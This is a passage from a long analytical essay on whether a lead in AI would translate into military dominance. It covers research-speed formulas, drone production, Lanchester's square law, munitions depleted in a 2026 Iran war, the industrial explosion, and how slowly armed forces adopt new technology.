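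The bottleneck formula gives a much smaller speed-up from the same 70 per cent. With *f* = 0.7 and *s* = 100, the speed-up is 3.3, and no value of *s* can raise it much further. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, 100 times as much cognitive work makes progress about 11 times faster at first, and a million times as much makes it about 1,400 times faster. The comparison is rough, because 70 per cent is a share of spending rather than time. The results differ because MacAskill and Moorhouse's model assumes that researchers can always make up for a missing experiment by thinking harder, while the bottleneck formula assumes that they never can.

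MacAskill and Moorhouse give sensible but incomplete reasons for optimism. AI researchers could re-analyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and put the equivalent of millions of years of labour into designing the most important experiments. Robots could later run more of them. But in a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse model progress that increasingly has to wait for experiments that scientists can run only one after another. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then gives about 13 times the ordinary rate of progress, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". The forecast is much more sensitive to how far progress depends on such experiments than to the speed of AI.

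They also argue that slow fields need not hold back the average. There could be a century's progress even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, provided mathematics, computer science and computational biology raced ahead. That works for technology as a whole, but a weapon needs progress in particular fields. A missile with brilliant guidance software is useless without a heat shield, so it can't be completed until the heat shield is ready.

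They think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, though they allow that a few years might pass between the arrival of capable AI and the acceleration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* describes a similar forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who adds that powerful AI might secure the long-term dominance of Western democracies. AI researchers are less confident that the acceleration would come so soon. In a 2023 expert survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI and an 80 per cent chance within 30 years. A lead of half a year would matter much less if the acceleration came a decade or two after both sides had human-level AI.

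### What AI has done in physical research

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence that AI can replace slow laboratory work. Scientists have used it to predict more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. They note that AlphaFold does not explain why a protein folds as it does, and that experiments still give drug designers details it leaves out. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over about half a century. Few weapons problems have a public dataset that large. The best data on warheads, stealth coatings and submarine noise are secret, so a state would have to train its AI on its own laboratories' measurements.

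Newer work on materials is closer to weapons design. In 2025 Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft published a model that proposes inorganic materials with chosen properties. They made one of the proposed materials, and the property they measured was within 20 per cent of their target. That is a good first guess, but it is one sample, and an engineer choosing a material for a jet engine would want many more measurements, including of how it cracks after a thousand hours at high temperature.

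Neither result shows how much AI would speed up a whole development programme. Both make the early stages much faster, which in the formula raises *s* for work that AI could already speed up. Raising *f* would require machines that can build prototypes and run tests. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse judged that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, though improving rapidly.

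### Weapons nobody has imagined

The boldest claims about superintelligence concern weapons that nobody can yet describe, and a pipeline or a formula is little help in assessing those. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally ascribed to "gods and God". Rendall and colleagues add that humans who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them, unable to foresee rifles or the logging that destroys their forest.

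Fearon calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which players make up the rules as they go. If an AI could hack into a country's nuclear command system, the country could disconnect the system from outside networks, but someone could then suppose that the AI can brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to that, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the country's five biggest problems. He argues that if an AI can be assumed to have any power, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build one would make little sense, he says, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

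His conclusion is too strong. A government can assign a modest probability to an unforeseeable weapon and hedge against it, for example by keeping several kinds of forces, without bombing every data centre. But the comparison with gorillas supports a race even less. If people cannot foresee the weapon, they also cannot foresee whether it would arrive within a six-month lead, whether the state would control it, or whether it would defeat a nuclear-armed rival.

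Pimpale suggests that an early superintelligence would probably develop technologies people already know about before unknown ones, because they are easier, so the first dangerous weapons should be ones that engineers expect within 20 to 50 years anyway. His example is H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. The example favors his rule, since Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed useful atomic energy as late as 1933. Surprises can also come from research with no military purpose. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that deeper understanding of the world brings more power both to improve it and to damage it. The chemists who discovered nuclear fission in 1938, for example, were not looking for a weapon. Pimpale's rule is therefore a reasonable guide to the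 first few years of superintelligence, but a poor one to what might follow if progress kept accelerating.

Fearon tries to set limits that would hold for any intelligence, but he says they are loose. The laws of physics rule out faster-than-light travel, but they permit nearly every weapon that anyone has seriously proposed, including drone swarms and much better sensors.

Randomness is more useful to a defender. If a general chooses among four routes of attack by tossing coins in private, no enemy, however clever, can predict the choice. An enemy who can block one route will stop the attack a quarter of the time. But randomness doesn't make up for weakness. An enemy with enough forces to block all four routes will stop the attack every time, and one with good sensors can wait to see which way the army moves.

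Complexity limits what AGI could predict. Fearon doubts that it could forecast next week's lottery numbers, or whether it will rain in Beijing on a given day far in the future, because tiny unseen causes have large effects. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* considers the same problem in the brain, where neurons can behave either chaotically or regularly. So it is unclear whether chaos makes a commander's decisions unpredictable. An AI that guessed them correctly 70 per cent of the time would be a great help in war, even though it could not be certain of any one decision.

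The mathematics of computing sets another limit. Fearon cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, for constraints from computational complexity and the laws of physics. Geist and Moon present the paper as a preliminary framework. For some problems, the number of possible answers grows exponentially with the problem's size. Sixty yes-or-no choices have about a billion billion combinations, and each further choice doubles the number. *Universal Limits on Intelligence* lists scheduling, optimal planning and simulation among the tasks with this difficulty. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no fast method can solve the hardest of these problems exactly. If they are right, a superintelligence won't find one either.

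The theory concerns the worst cases, and real problems often have a structure that makes them easier. Finding the shortest route through many points is one of these hard problems, yet in 2006 mathematicians found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points. A drone swarm also doesn't need the best possible plan, only a better one than the defender's. The limits matter more where an attacker must get everything right, as in finding every submarine or stopping every missile, and where the defender can deliberately make the problem harder with decoys.

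Fearon's most practical point is that rulers considering such an attack would have no data from earlier wars of the same kind with which to estimate its chance of success. An AI could run better simulations, but it would still be very hard to tell whether its forecast was accurate or badly misleading. A long record of correct forecasts on matters that people could check would earn the system some trust. Its owner would still have to decide whether that record carried over to a kind of war that nobody had ever fought, and would have only one attempt.

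## Building autonomous forces in large numbers

Autonomous forces are drones and other weapons that find and attack targets with little or no human direction. An AI lead should affect the battlefield sooner through these weapons than through new missiles or aircraft, because better software can improve drones an army already owns and small drones are much easier to build than warships. But even with a tested design, the number a state can build depends mostly on its factories and suppliers. The United States leads in AI but is weak in both for small drones.

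### What better software adds

People still fly most military drones by remote control. In a typical attack on a vehicle, a pilot watches the drone's camera feed and steers by radio, so a defender who jams the radio can make the drone miss. Paul Scharre (2026), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, describes two Ukrainian responses in the Foreign Affairs essay *Losing the War of the Future*. Many Ukrainian drones have terminal guidance, which steers them the last several hundred metres to the target if jamming cuts the link. Ukraine also builds strike drones that can fly 600 miles without GPS, navigating by comparing their camera images with stored satellite images.

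Some Russian drones get around radio jamming without relying on software, by trailing a miles-long, ultrathin fibre-optic cable, according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*. But these drones still need a pilot at the other end of the cable. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor or nonexistent connections. In those conditions, a drone that can finish its mission alone is much more useful than one that can't.

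In a hypothetical case, an army launches 1,000 piloted drones. Jamming stops 60 per cent of them and half of the rest hit their targets, which makes 200 hits. If terminal guidance software cuts the share lost to jamming to 30 per cent, the same number of drones scores 350 hits. Without that software, the army would need 750 more drones to match that.

Terminal guidance only has to track a target that a person has chosen. Scharre expects later drones to search wide areas and choose their own targets, which is harder. The software must distinguish a working tank from a burnt-out one or a decoy, and an error may waste the drone or kill civilians or friendly soldiers.

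Coordination matters when many drones attack together. If ten drones each pick one of ten vehicles at random, some will pick the same vehicle, and on average they will hit only 6.5 of the ten. Drones that share information can divide up the targets and hit all ten, about 50% more. They can also arrive at the same moment from several directions, giving the defenders more targets than they can shoot at.

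Autonomy also reduces the number of operators a drone force needs. Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, and each one flown by remote control needs an operator. In an opinion piece, *The Arsenal of Autonomy*, Xen and Creedican picture a modern drone battalion that can fly 50 to 100 drones at once and keeps thousands more in reserve. (Xen is the pseudonym of an American special operations veteran who has fought alongside Ukrainians.) Scharre thinks operators will eventually command swarms of hundreds or thousands. Swarming software was still at an early stage in Ukraine when Xen and Creedican wrote.

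Hardware limits on cheap drones weaken the connection between a lead in AI models and a lead in drones. The most capable models run in data centres, and a drone that costs a few hundred dollars can carry only a small chip. A large model can help engineers write and train the small program on board, but a rival may be able to make a good enough program with a much weaker model.

### Numbers against quality

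The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War why numbers count for so much when both sides can aim their fire. Let *x* and *y* be the numbers of units on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the rate at which one unit of *x* and one unit of *y* destroy enemies. Then

d*x*/d*t* = −*b* *y*  and  d*y*/d*t* = −*a* *x*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *a* *x*² − *b* *y*² stays constant throughout the fight. The side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins, which is why this is called the square law. If one side has three times as many units, each enemy unit must be nine times as effective to make the fight even. Numbers count twice because the larger side fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

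*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, concludes that the US military should look for ways to use AI in forces that rely on mass. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates the advantage of numbers with a battle between 300 autonomous fighters and 950 cheap drones, in which each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone. It calculates each side's strength by multiplying the effectiveness of its aircraft by the square of their number, which gives 9 × 300², or 810,000, for the fighters and 950², or 902,500, for the drones. The drones win with about 300 left. The fighters destroy about 650 drones, only about two each, because the drones shoot down so many fighters early.

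The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Three Mustangs for every Me 262 would have cancelled that advantage. The RAND researchers suggest that this is about the largest edge in quality anyone can expect against a sophisticated enemy of similar standing.

AI makes large forces cheaper to build. An autonomous aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. RAND estimates, according to ScienceBlog, that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. An air force could therefore buy 4.7 robots for the price of one J-20, and under the square law each J-20 would have to be 22 times as effective as each robot for the two sides to be evenly matched. Three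 robots would cost about two-thirds as much as one J-20. The comparison leaves out range and payload, which might matter more than price over the Pacific.

The square law assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy unit and that survivors immediately switch to new targets. It fails when geography or logistics lets only a few units fight at a time, for example because there are too few airfields within range. In the extreme case, where the fighting is a series of duels, a threefold advantage in numbers is worth only a threefold advantage in effectiveness. The same holds if units fire blindly into an area.

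It also fits one-way attack drones badly, because the squaring comes from survivors that keep shooting, and a drone that explodes on its target cannot attack another. Numbers can still have a disproportionate effect when they exceed what the defender can shoot down. If a base can shoot down 50 drones in one attack, 50 drones score no hits and 60 score up to ten.

Finally, numbers help little if a side cannot see or reach its enemy. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq lost about 100 tanks for every one the coalition lost, far beyond the ratio of nine, and a larger Iraqi army would probably just have lost more tanks. RAND's limit on quality applies between near-equals, whereas Aschenbrenner forecasts that a lead in superintelligence would put a major power in Iraq's position. The square law doesn't refute that forecast, but it does show how large the gap in quality would have to be against a rival that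 could build many more weapons.

### Who builds the drones

Ukraine produces four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, according to Scharre, although the American economy is 140 times as large. The Pentagon's Replicator programme of 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. The Pentagon has since committed over $1 billion to 340,000 drones by 2027, or roughly $3,000 each, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028. Scharre blames the shortfall on decades of building small numbers of very advanced weapons, which left the United States without a large industry for small drones.

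Russia has made tens of thousands of long-range drones from Iranian designs. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024, a number that outsiders can't check. China does not publish its military output, but its civilian drone industry is the largest in the world. The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for hobbyist drones, from which small military drones were developed. Drones made in America often contain Chinese parts, which would presumably become unavailable in a war with China.

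China's advantage extends to the machines that factories use. Chinese factories installed 295,000 of the 542,000 new industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, or 54 per cent, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, finds that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, and sometimes only six to nine, but more than two years in most Western countries. American companies can narrow the difference by refitting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

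Large numbers of drones have led to a deadlock in Ukraine over a "kill zone" some 20 miles deep. They cause most Russian casualties, up to 90 per cent according to The Week, and have made it hard for either army to mass its forces. But both sides have many drones, so the war is weaker evidence of what would happen if only one side had them in large numbers.

### What the Iran war used up

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran tested an advanced force against a weaker enemy with many cheap weapons. In 39 days, from 28 February to 8 April, American forces carried out over 13,000 strikes. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. The United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 missiles and drones, but at a very high price. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and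 an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates, so each Shahed shot down with a Patriot cost the defenders at least 100 times what it cost Iran.

Cheaper interceptors could reverse this. The American Merops costs around $15,000, which is less than half the high estimate for a Shahed but twice the low one. The United States would need very large numbers of them, and Scharre says it must expand production just to keep pace.

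The more lasting damage was to American missile stocks. American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They had bought an average of 86 a year over the previous ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*. They also used between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors, and industry was due to deliver only 172 in fiscal 2026. Estimates for THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude, vary more widely. Scharre puts use at 50 to 80 per cent of the stock, while the Payne Institute's *Iran War Supplemental* (2026) puts it at about 40 per cent and replacement time at three to eight years.

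The inventories are secret, so analysts reconstruct them from budget documents. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth has called the shortage a "manufactured story", according to *The American Military's Center of Gravity*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. His department's budget request for fiscal 2027, drawn up before the war, suggests that the Pentagon wants far larger stocks. The request includes more than $70 billion for missiles and bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*. Breaking Defense's *The Pentagon wants a 188 percent bump for missile procurement* (2026) found that experts agreed the increase exceeds what industry can produce.

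Money cannot buy these missiles quickly. The Navy asked for 785 Tomahawks in the 2027 budget, and CSIS expects the first to arrive in March 2030, after 34 months of production, and wartime losses to be replaced late that year. Patriot stocks should recover by mid-2029. PBS's *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons* quotes CSIS as saying that "the problem today isn't money; it's time". American AI models lead Chinese ones by seven months, about a fifth of the time needed to build one order of Tomahawks.

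A war with China could bring ten times as many targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions*. The Pentagon is therefore moving towards cheaper weapons. McGinn and Dilts calculate in *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* that about 49 per cent of the munitions in the 2027 request cost less than $600,000 each, and that the share will pass 70 per cent in 2031. American industry can move fast when a product is simple and the order is large. After Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half.

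### Factories that build factories

People have run the factories so far, but some writers expect that to change. They think machines that build more machines could multiply output far beyond any wartime record, a process they call the industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide this process into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers; in the second, robots build more robots; and in the third, manufacturing assembles products atom by atom. They also discuss the argument that output could double every week.

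Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more modest calculation. He assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do and can also control robots. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour would then pay for itself in about six weeks of work around the clock. Today extra factories would stand idle for lack of workers. If robots could do the work, an economy could put nearly all its output into more factories, power plants and robots, and its growth would compound.

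Binder calculates the growth rate from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. John von Neumann's method then gives the fastest growth at which each industry still receives all its inputs. With American production methods of 2017 and no new technology, output doubles roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

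The existing economy is badly suited to such growth, since it makes many consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder models the change in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, beginning with a simplified version. Let *g* be the growth rate of the automated sector, *κ* the value of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and *s* the share of national output that investors put into the sector each year. Total output then doubles after

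*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *g* *κ*/*s*)

Because *s* is inside a logarithm, the doubling time depends only weakly on the amount invested. Investing 13 per cent of national output gives a doubling in about five years, and investing 0.1 per cent gives one in about twelve.

In his fuller model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts small. Electricity grows the slowest of the important industries, because the economy already uses so much of it and new power plants need so much equipment. Its output takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Running all equipment day and night cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it back to about four years. Even much more expensive ores would slow growth only a little, because mining is about 1 per cent of output, although cheap oil would run out after the economy had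 grown severalfold.

| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| World drone output, 2022–2025 (Denain and Rivière) | 33 months |
| Drones after a sudden jump in demand, with human workers (Denain and Rivière) | 10–16 months |
| First doubling of electricity under full automation (Binder) | about 4 years |
| Automated economy once it has adjusted, with 2017 methods (Binder) | about 1 year |
| The same with methods that suit robots (Binder) | 4–8 months |

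The last estimate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, in which Binder lets producers change their methods, for example by building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

Denain and Rivière base their forecast on past emergencies and leave out robots that build robots. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. American and European output of artillery shells was flat before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and grew 1.7-fold a year afterwards. Drone production can respond to demand faster than production of most goods because small workshops can assemble drones. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030. The supply of reducers, the precision gears in robots' joints, would limit production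 of humanoid robots. The present supply is enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

Binder's calculation is strongest as a reply to people who think material shortages would stop an automated economy from growing quickly. It is much weaker as a forecast. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder acknowledges that current AI is not close to AGI and that regulation would slow deployment, but he argues that a few years' delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting the world economy, but a state's lead may last a few months, and a delay of a few years could outlast it.

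### A race between two producers

Suppose the leader in AI starts out making one million drones a year and doubles that rate every year, while its rival makes a steady three million a year. After *t* years the leader has built (2^*t* − 1)/ln 2 million drones and the rival 3*t* million.

| Years | Leader's yearly rate | Leader's total | Rival's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 1.4 million | 3 million |
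| 2 | 4 million | 4.3 million | 6 million |
| 2.75 | 6.7 million | 8.3 million | 8.3 million |
| 4 | 16 million | 21.6 million | 12 million |
| 5 | 32 million | 44.7 million | 15 million |

The leader's production rate passes the rival's after about 19 months, but the totals become equal only after about two years and nine months. Until then the rival has more drones, and if its government expected to be overtaken, it might decide to fight early. After one year the rival has 2.1 times as many drones. To make up for that, the leader's drones would have to be 4.3 times as effective under the square law, or 2.1 times if strength is only proportional to numbers. Better guidance might achieve the lower figure. Drones also go out of date as jammers improve, which helps the leader because the current production rate then matters more than the total.

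The result depends on the assumptions. If the rival's output also grows, doubling every 33 months as world output has, the totals meet after about three years and ten months. If the rival's output stays at three million but the leader first spends two years building factories, they meet after nearly five and a half years.

The rival would probably expand its own output too, particularly if its AI were only months behind. When both states double their output every year, a threefold advantage in starting capacity is equivalent to a head start of 19 months. A seven-month lead multiplies the leader's output by only 1.5, so a rival that began with more than 1.5 times the capacity would stay ahead indefinitely. In the early years, when output might take four years to double, the same lead would raise the leader's output by only about 11 per cent. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian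 state could reach AGI second and still come to dominate industry. By this arithmetic, a state with China's share of the world's robots could, unless the leader had weapons good enough to make numbers irrelevant or used its lead to stop the rival from automating.

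## How long armed forces take to adopt new technology

Even if the leader wins such a production race, its armed forces have to learn to use what its factories make. The time this takes, called the adoption lag, counts towards conversion time in the timing rule. The lag can differ by years between two states whose AI is months apart.

Before an army can use 10,000 drones that choose their own targets, procurement officials have to sign contracts and testers have to certify the drones. Military lawyers check whether the drones can tell soldiers from civilians. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its members to review the legality of every new weapon, and the United States, which never ratified it, has similar rules. The army also needs doctrine, meaning agreed methods of fighting, that sets out who may launch the drones and how close to its own troops. Crews and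 commanders have to train with them. The software needs labelled pictures of the enemy's current vehicles, and headquarters needs a secure network to send secret target information to the units. Finally, an officer has to be willing to launch the drones and answer for what they hit.

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on his years as an Army aviation officer to show how slow adoption can be. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025. A more serious example is the pairing of helicopters with drones. A brigade tried this with Apache attack helicopters in Iraq in 2006, and its commander said the mission success rate rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95. From 2014 the Army built whole units around the idea, but it used an ageing drone, the Shadow, mainly to give pilots another view. Units began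 to leave their Shadows behind when they went to war, yet the programme lasted until 2025. The Army had the equipment and a successful trial in 2006, but over the next 19 years it never worked out a way of fighting that made good use of the equipment.

### Money and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, explains such cases with his "adoption-capacity theory", from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He expects the spread of a military innovation to depend on its cost, which is lower if civilian industry already makes something similar, and on how much an organisation must change to use it. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but left most of an army's habits unchanged. Suicide bombing is cheap, but older armed groups with established methods tended not to adopt it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and forced navies to reorganise,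 so very few states mastered them.

On this theory, AI models should be easy to buy and hard to use well. Private investors have already paid for their development, and an extra copy costs little, but an army that wants to use them for more than writing reports faster has to change who makes which decisions. The theory only partly supports sceptics of AI dominance. If an innovation is hard to absorb, the leader needs longer to turn its lead into military power, but its imitators also need longer to catch up, and a leader that reorganises first may keep its advantage for years.

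The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a state's capacity to spread a technology matters more than inventing it first. In his account of the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. Armed forces draw on the same skills and suppliers as these industries.

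Ding's argument is about technologies with many uses and about decades of growth, so it has little bearing on a single weapon that a small unit can operate. The US Army Air Forces formed a special bomber group to deliver the atomic bomb in December 1944. The group destroyed Hiroshima less than eight months later, while the rest of the armed forces fought on as before. Dominance theorists can therefore accept nearly everything Ding says if they expect a wonder weapon, but not if they expect swarms of autonomous weapons to replace existing armies.

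### Carriers and tanks

Britain invented the modern aircraft carrier. HMS Argus, the first with a full-length flight deck, joined the Royal Navy in September 1918. But in April of that year the government had transferred the navy's aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, whose leaders cared more about bombing from land. The navy regained full control of its carrier aircraft only in 1939, and in the two decades between, few naval officers built careers in flying.

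The US Navy's first aircraft carrier, USS Langley, was a converted coal ship that entered service in 1922. The Navy already had a Bureau of Aeronautics, and from 1926 a law reserved command of carriers for aviators, which gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to fly. Captain Joseph Reeves experimented on the Langley and raised the number of aircraft it could operate from about 14 to 42 by speeding up landings and parking aircraft on deck. In an exercise in January 1929, the carrier Saratoga left the main fleet and launched a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal. The British carrier HMS Illustrious, which entered service in 1940, carried 36 aircraft at first, partly because of its armoured hangar, while American carriers of the period carried about twice as many. The Japanese navy, which had learned carrier flying from a British mission in the early 1920s, sent six carriers together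 against Pearl Harbor in 1941.

Britain first used tanks in 1916 and France in 1917. Germany built only about 20 during the First World War, and the Treaty of Versailles then banned it from having any. In May 1940 France had roughly 3,000 modern tanks facing about 2,500 German ones, and the best French models had thicker armour and better guns than most German ones. But most French tanks had no radio, and their commanders were alone in the turret and also had to load and fire the gun. The French army had spread many of its tanks among infantry units. It had some light mechanised divisions, but formed its first heavy armoured divisions only in January 1940.

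Germany formed its first three panzer divisions in October 1935 and had ten by 1940, each combining tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers who trained together. Panzer divisions crossed the Meuse around 13 May 1940. On 14 May a French armoured division was ready to counter-attack near Sedan, but its corps commander spread its tanks along a defensive line instead. The panzer divisions reached the Channel a week after crossing the Meuse.

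Organisation was not the only cause. Germany also had the stronger air force, and Weisiger is right that its plan was a gamble. In the carrier case, the aircraft of 1918 were too weak to sink a battleship at sea, so part of the 24 years before the Battle of Midway was spent waiting for better engines. Even so, in both cases the inventors lost their lead to states that reorganised sooner, although France and Britain had good designs. If AI had given the French a better tank in 1939, it would probably have gone to the infantry units.

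### Adoption in 2026

Defense Secretary Hegseth signed the current American strategy for military AI on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wants the newest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and officials who refuse a request for data from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. The strategy's seven lead projects include swarm tactics, AI agents for battle management and a plan to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a system does something other than what its users intend.

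The Pentagon's AI-acceleration strategy is its third in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), and its order to make data centrally available repeats a four-year-old goal. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for defence programme managers, Courtney discusses Hegseth's demand for speed alongside binding provisions of the annual defence act, which no Pentagon board can waive.

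The easy part of adoption, getting people to use a chatbot, has gone quickly. More than 1.3 million of the Pentagon's three million people used its chatbot service, GenAI.mil, within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. They entered tens of millions of prompts, an average of roughly 15 to 75 each, so use was widespread but light.

Certification delays could cancel the American lead in AI models. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says the US military sometimes takes over a year to certify a vendor and its model. China's best models are about seven months behind America's, so an American unit with a year-old model would be about five months behind the newest Chinese one. If Hegseth's 30-day rule worked, the unit would be about six months ahead. The Chinese military must have delays of its own, so neither figure measures the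 gap between actual forces, but the 11 months saved by the rule would be longer than America's current seven-month lead.

Armed forces have gone furthest in adopting AI for targeting. Maven, a system that the Pentagon started in 2017 and the company Palantir now develops, uses computer vision to find possible targets in images. Steckler reports an intelligence official's estimate that computer vision raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. The second increase came quickly because Maven already had the data connections, the security approvals and users who knew the system. A state that has done this slow work can install a better model in weeks, so an AI lead becomes useful much sooner in an existing system than in a new kind of force.

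But the number of targets is a poor measure of military success. Steckler notes that the bombing of Iran did not readily produce good strategic results, and neither did the hundreds of thousands of attack sorties over Vietnam. Access to the AI behind the fivefold gain was also insecure. The Cipher Brief reports that Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and that it sued after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A government whose best models belong to private companies may have to settle such disputes before it can use those models.

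Behind the front line, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks without constant instruction) could draft plans, compare options and organise supplies. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer think such agents could help military staffs, but call for more computing power, networks that survive cyber attack, and officers who understand AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends putting AI tools into command centres during real operations, so that engineers get feedback and the number of experienced users grows. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, looks beyond present systems and concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Its owner would have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

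Much less is known about the Chinese military. The Cipher Brief describes fast deployment of autonomous drones, doctrinal work on swarms, and a political system that lets the military draw civilian AI firms directly into its modernisation. Its only concrete example of the military using DeepSeek's models is in health care. Steckler cites reports that Chinese soldiers train for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms.

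Horowitz's theory gives reasons to doubt that China will adopt AI much faster. The Chinese military has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent experience to learn from. For years its own press has complained that some commanders can't judge a situation or make operational decisions. The Communist Party expelled nine senior officers in October 2025, and officers who fear a purge may not want to report failed experiments. But leaders who distrust their commanders may be more willing to rely on machines.

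### Reliability

If a CNN report is right, Hegseth's trade of reliability for speed has already been tested. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an alarm in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, about a Chinese ship supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which draws on CNN's account, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format and sent it out. Military aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials discovered the mistake.

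CNN relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not commented. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* reports that CNN could not establish what the ship carried or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), a commentary for The Intercept, draws on the same CNN story, so it is not independent confirmation. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one of CNN's sources. Nobody boarded the ship, and there is no public evidence that China knew of the plan. The account is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is accurate, the chatbot's error was dangerous mainly because it reached commanders in the same form as a report that people had checked.

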